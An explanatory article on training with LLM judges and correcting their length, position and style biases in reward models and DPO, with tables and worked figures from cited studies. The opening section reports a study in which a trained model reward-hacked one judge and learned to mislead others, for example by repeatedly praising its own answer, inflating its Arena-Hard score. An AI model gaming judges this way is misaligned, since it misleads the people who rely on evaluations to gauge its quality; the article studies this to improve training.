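Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the effect of training a model this way. They treated the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as correct and trained two smaller pairwise judges to imitate them. The judge that reasoned before giving its verdict matched gpt-oss-120b 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the judge that answered immediately. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against each judge, rewarding every answer by the share of the model's other answers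 that it beat.

The model trained against the judge without reasoning learned to score well with that judge but did badly by the standard, a failure known as reward hacking. The model trained against the reasoning judge did very well by the standard too. But the researchers read its answers and found that it had learned to mislead LLM judges, for example by repeatedly praising its own response.

These answers also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The small model scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to the 86.8% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. Both scores were calculated with style control, but this adjusts only for the features its designers included.

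Both judges had looked reliable before training, when they compared ordinary answers. But training makes a model produce more of the answers the judge overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent in the original test. A bias measured on ordinary answers may therefore be a poor predictor of how much a model can gain by exploiting the judge.

### Corrections that target length and style

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to stop answers from getting longer. Each cell in the table gives the average answer length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary training. A dash means the paper reports no successful run.

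| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty in the reward | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Stronger pull towards the starting model | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Preference data balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Extra pairs with off-topic answers | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

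A length penalty was the most direct correction but the least reliable, because on two datasets the reward failed to rise during training. Another correction was to balance the data by discarding pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, and by the same amounts. On Stack, balancing produced answers shorter than the starting model's and better than those from ordinary training, but on WebGPT it left the reward model barely more accurate than guessing.

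The method in the last row adds training pairs that teach the reward model to prefer a rejected answer that was written for the question over a good answer to a different question. On WebGPT, this made answers 40% shorter with almost no loss in win rate, though the pairs don't target length. The judges may have liked long answers, so the shorter ones could have been better than the longer ones. No method worked on all three datasets.

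A reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of which correction would work. On Stack, balancing lowered accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, but the trained model improved. If the test labels also favour long answers, a reward model that stops relying on length will lose accuracy on them. Lee and colleagues similarly compared two prompts for their labeller and found that the less accurate reward model led to better summaries.

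#### Adding a length term to DPO

DPO has no separate reward to penalise, so the correction has to go into the training formula. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes the loss for each pair to

−log σ(Δ + α × (length of winner − length of loser)).

Here Δ measures how much more the winner's probability has risen during training than the loser's, and α sets the strength of the correction. When the winner is longer, the added term accounts for part of its win, so the model learns less from the pair.

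When α is 0.01 and Δ is zero, a pair of equally long answers has a training weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 if the winner is 100 tokens longer and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The paper reports better results on length-controlled evaluations. But the developer must choose α and, as with corrections to rankings, can't tell from ordinary verdicts how much of the preference for longer answers is justified.

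Some of the growth in length may come from DPO itself. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and changes how the method calculates the probability of an answer. The researchers report that answers were 10% to 40% shorter and performance improved.

#### Counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models by training them on new pairs in which the rejected answer had a given feature, such as jargon. To make these pairs, they took existing ones in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer.

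Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did.

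The design of the pairs makes overcorrection likely. If the feature appears only in losing answers, the reward model learns to penalize it rather than ignore it. Adding the feature to some of the winning answers as well could prevent this. The study also didn't train a language model with the corrected reward model, so it doesn't show whether doing so would reduce jargon.

### Dropping pairs whose verdict flips

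To counter position bias, a developer can judge each pair in both orders and discard the pairs whose verdict changes. This is attractive because the labels on those pairs can be no better than chance. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, four judges' single-order verdicts on JudgeBench were correct on 60% to 69% of the pairs whose verdict stayed the same, but on only 47% to 51% of those whose verdict changed.

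Suppose that 30 of 100 pairs flip, and that the labels are 50% correct on those and 65% correct on the rest, or 60.5% correct overall. According to the bound for noisy labels, the value of a dataset grows with the number of pairs times (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. All 100 pairs are worth 100 × 0.21² = 4.4, and the 70 stable pairs are worth 70 × 0.30² = 6.3, so the developer has better data after discarding the flipped pairs.

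Other filters also seem to help. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs on which a separate reward model disagreed with the label, and models trained with DPO improved on almost all benchmarks. Gao and colleagues found that filtering by confidence helped against certain kinds of noise. Neither study filtered by flips, though, and a reward model used as a filter may add its own biases.

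One drawback of discarding pairs whose verdict flips when the answers are swapped is that most of these pairs contain answers close in quality. The remaining pairs teach a reward model to tell good answers from poor ones, but include few examples of small differences. Those differences matter when the reward model is used to train a language model, because it has to score many answers from that model to the same prompt.

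Filtering can also strengthen presentation bias. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the judge's length bias favours the longer one by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and its position term β is 1.5. The longer answer wins with probability σ(2.0) = 88% in the first slot and σ(−1.0) = 27% in the second, or 57% on average. If the two verdicts are independent, the longer answer wins both with probability 0.88 × 0.27 = 24%, and the shorter answer wins both with probability 0.12 × 0.73 = 9%. So the longer answer wins 73% of the pairs that the filter keeps.

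In this model, the log-odds on the surviving pairs are always twice the sum of the quality gap and the length effect, so the filter doubles both without changing their relative size. A developer who removes pairs whose verdict flips when the answers are swapped therefore still has to correct for length, and a reward model may learn the length preference more easily from the filtered data.

Filtering becomes impractical when the judge ranks a whole list of answers and the developer keeps only the top and bottom ones as a training pair. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) measured how often two orderings of the same list produced different pairs. With a small Qwen model as the judge, this happened between 76% and 93% of the time on five datasets, so filtering out the inconsistent pairs would leave few to train on. Training the judge to be consistent across orders reduced the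 rate to 36% on one dataset, but it remained between 65% and 82% on the others.

Averaging the labels, as Google's study did, keeps close pairs in the training data. If the judge's two verdicts conflict, the averaged label is near one half, which trains the reward model to score the answers as about equally good. This is useful when the answers are close in quality, but if one is clearly better and the judge failed to detect it, the reward model learns to miss the difference too.
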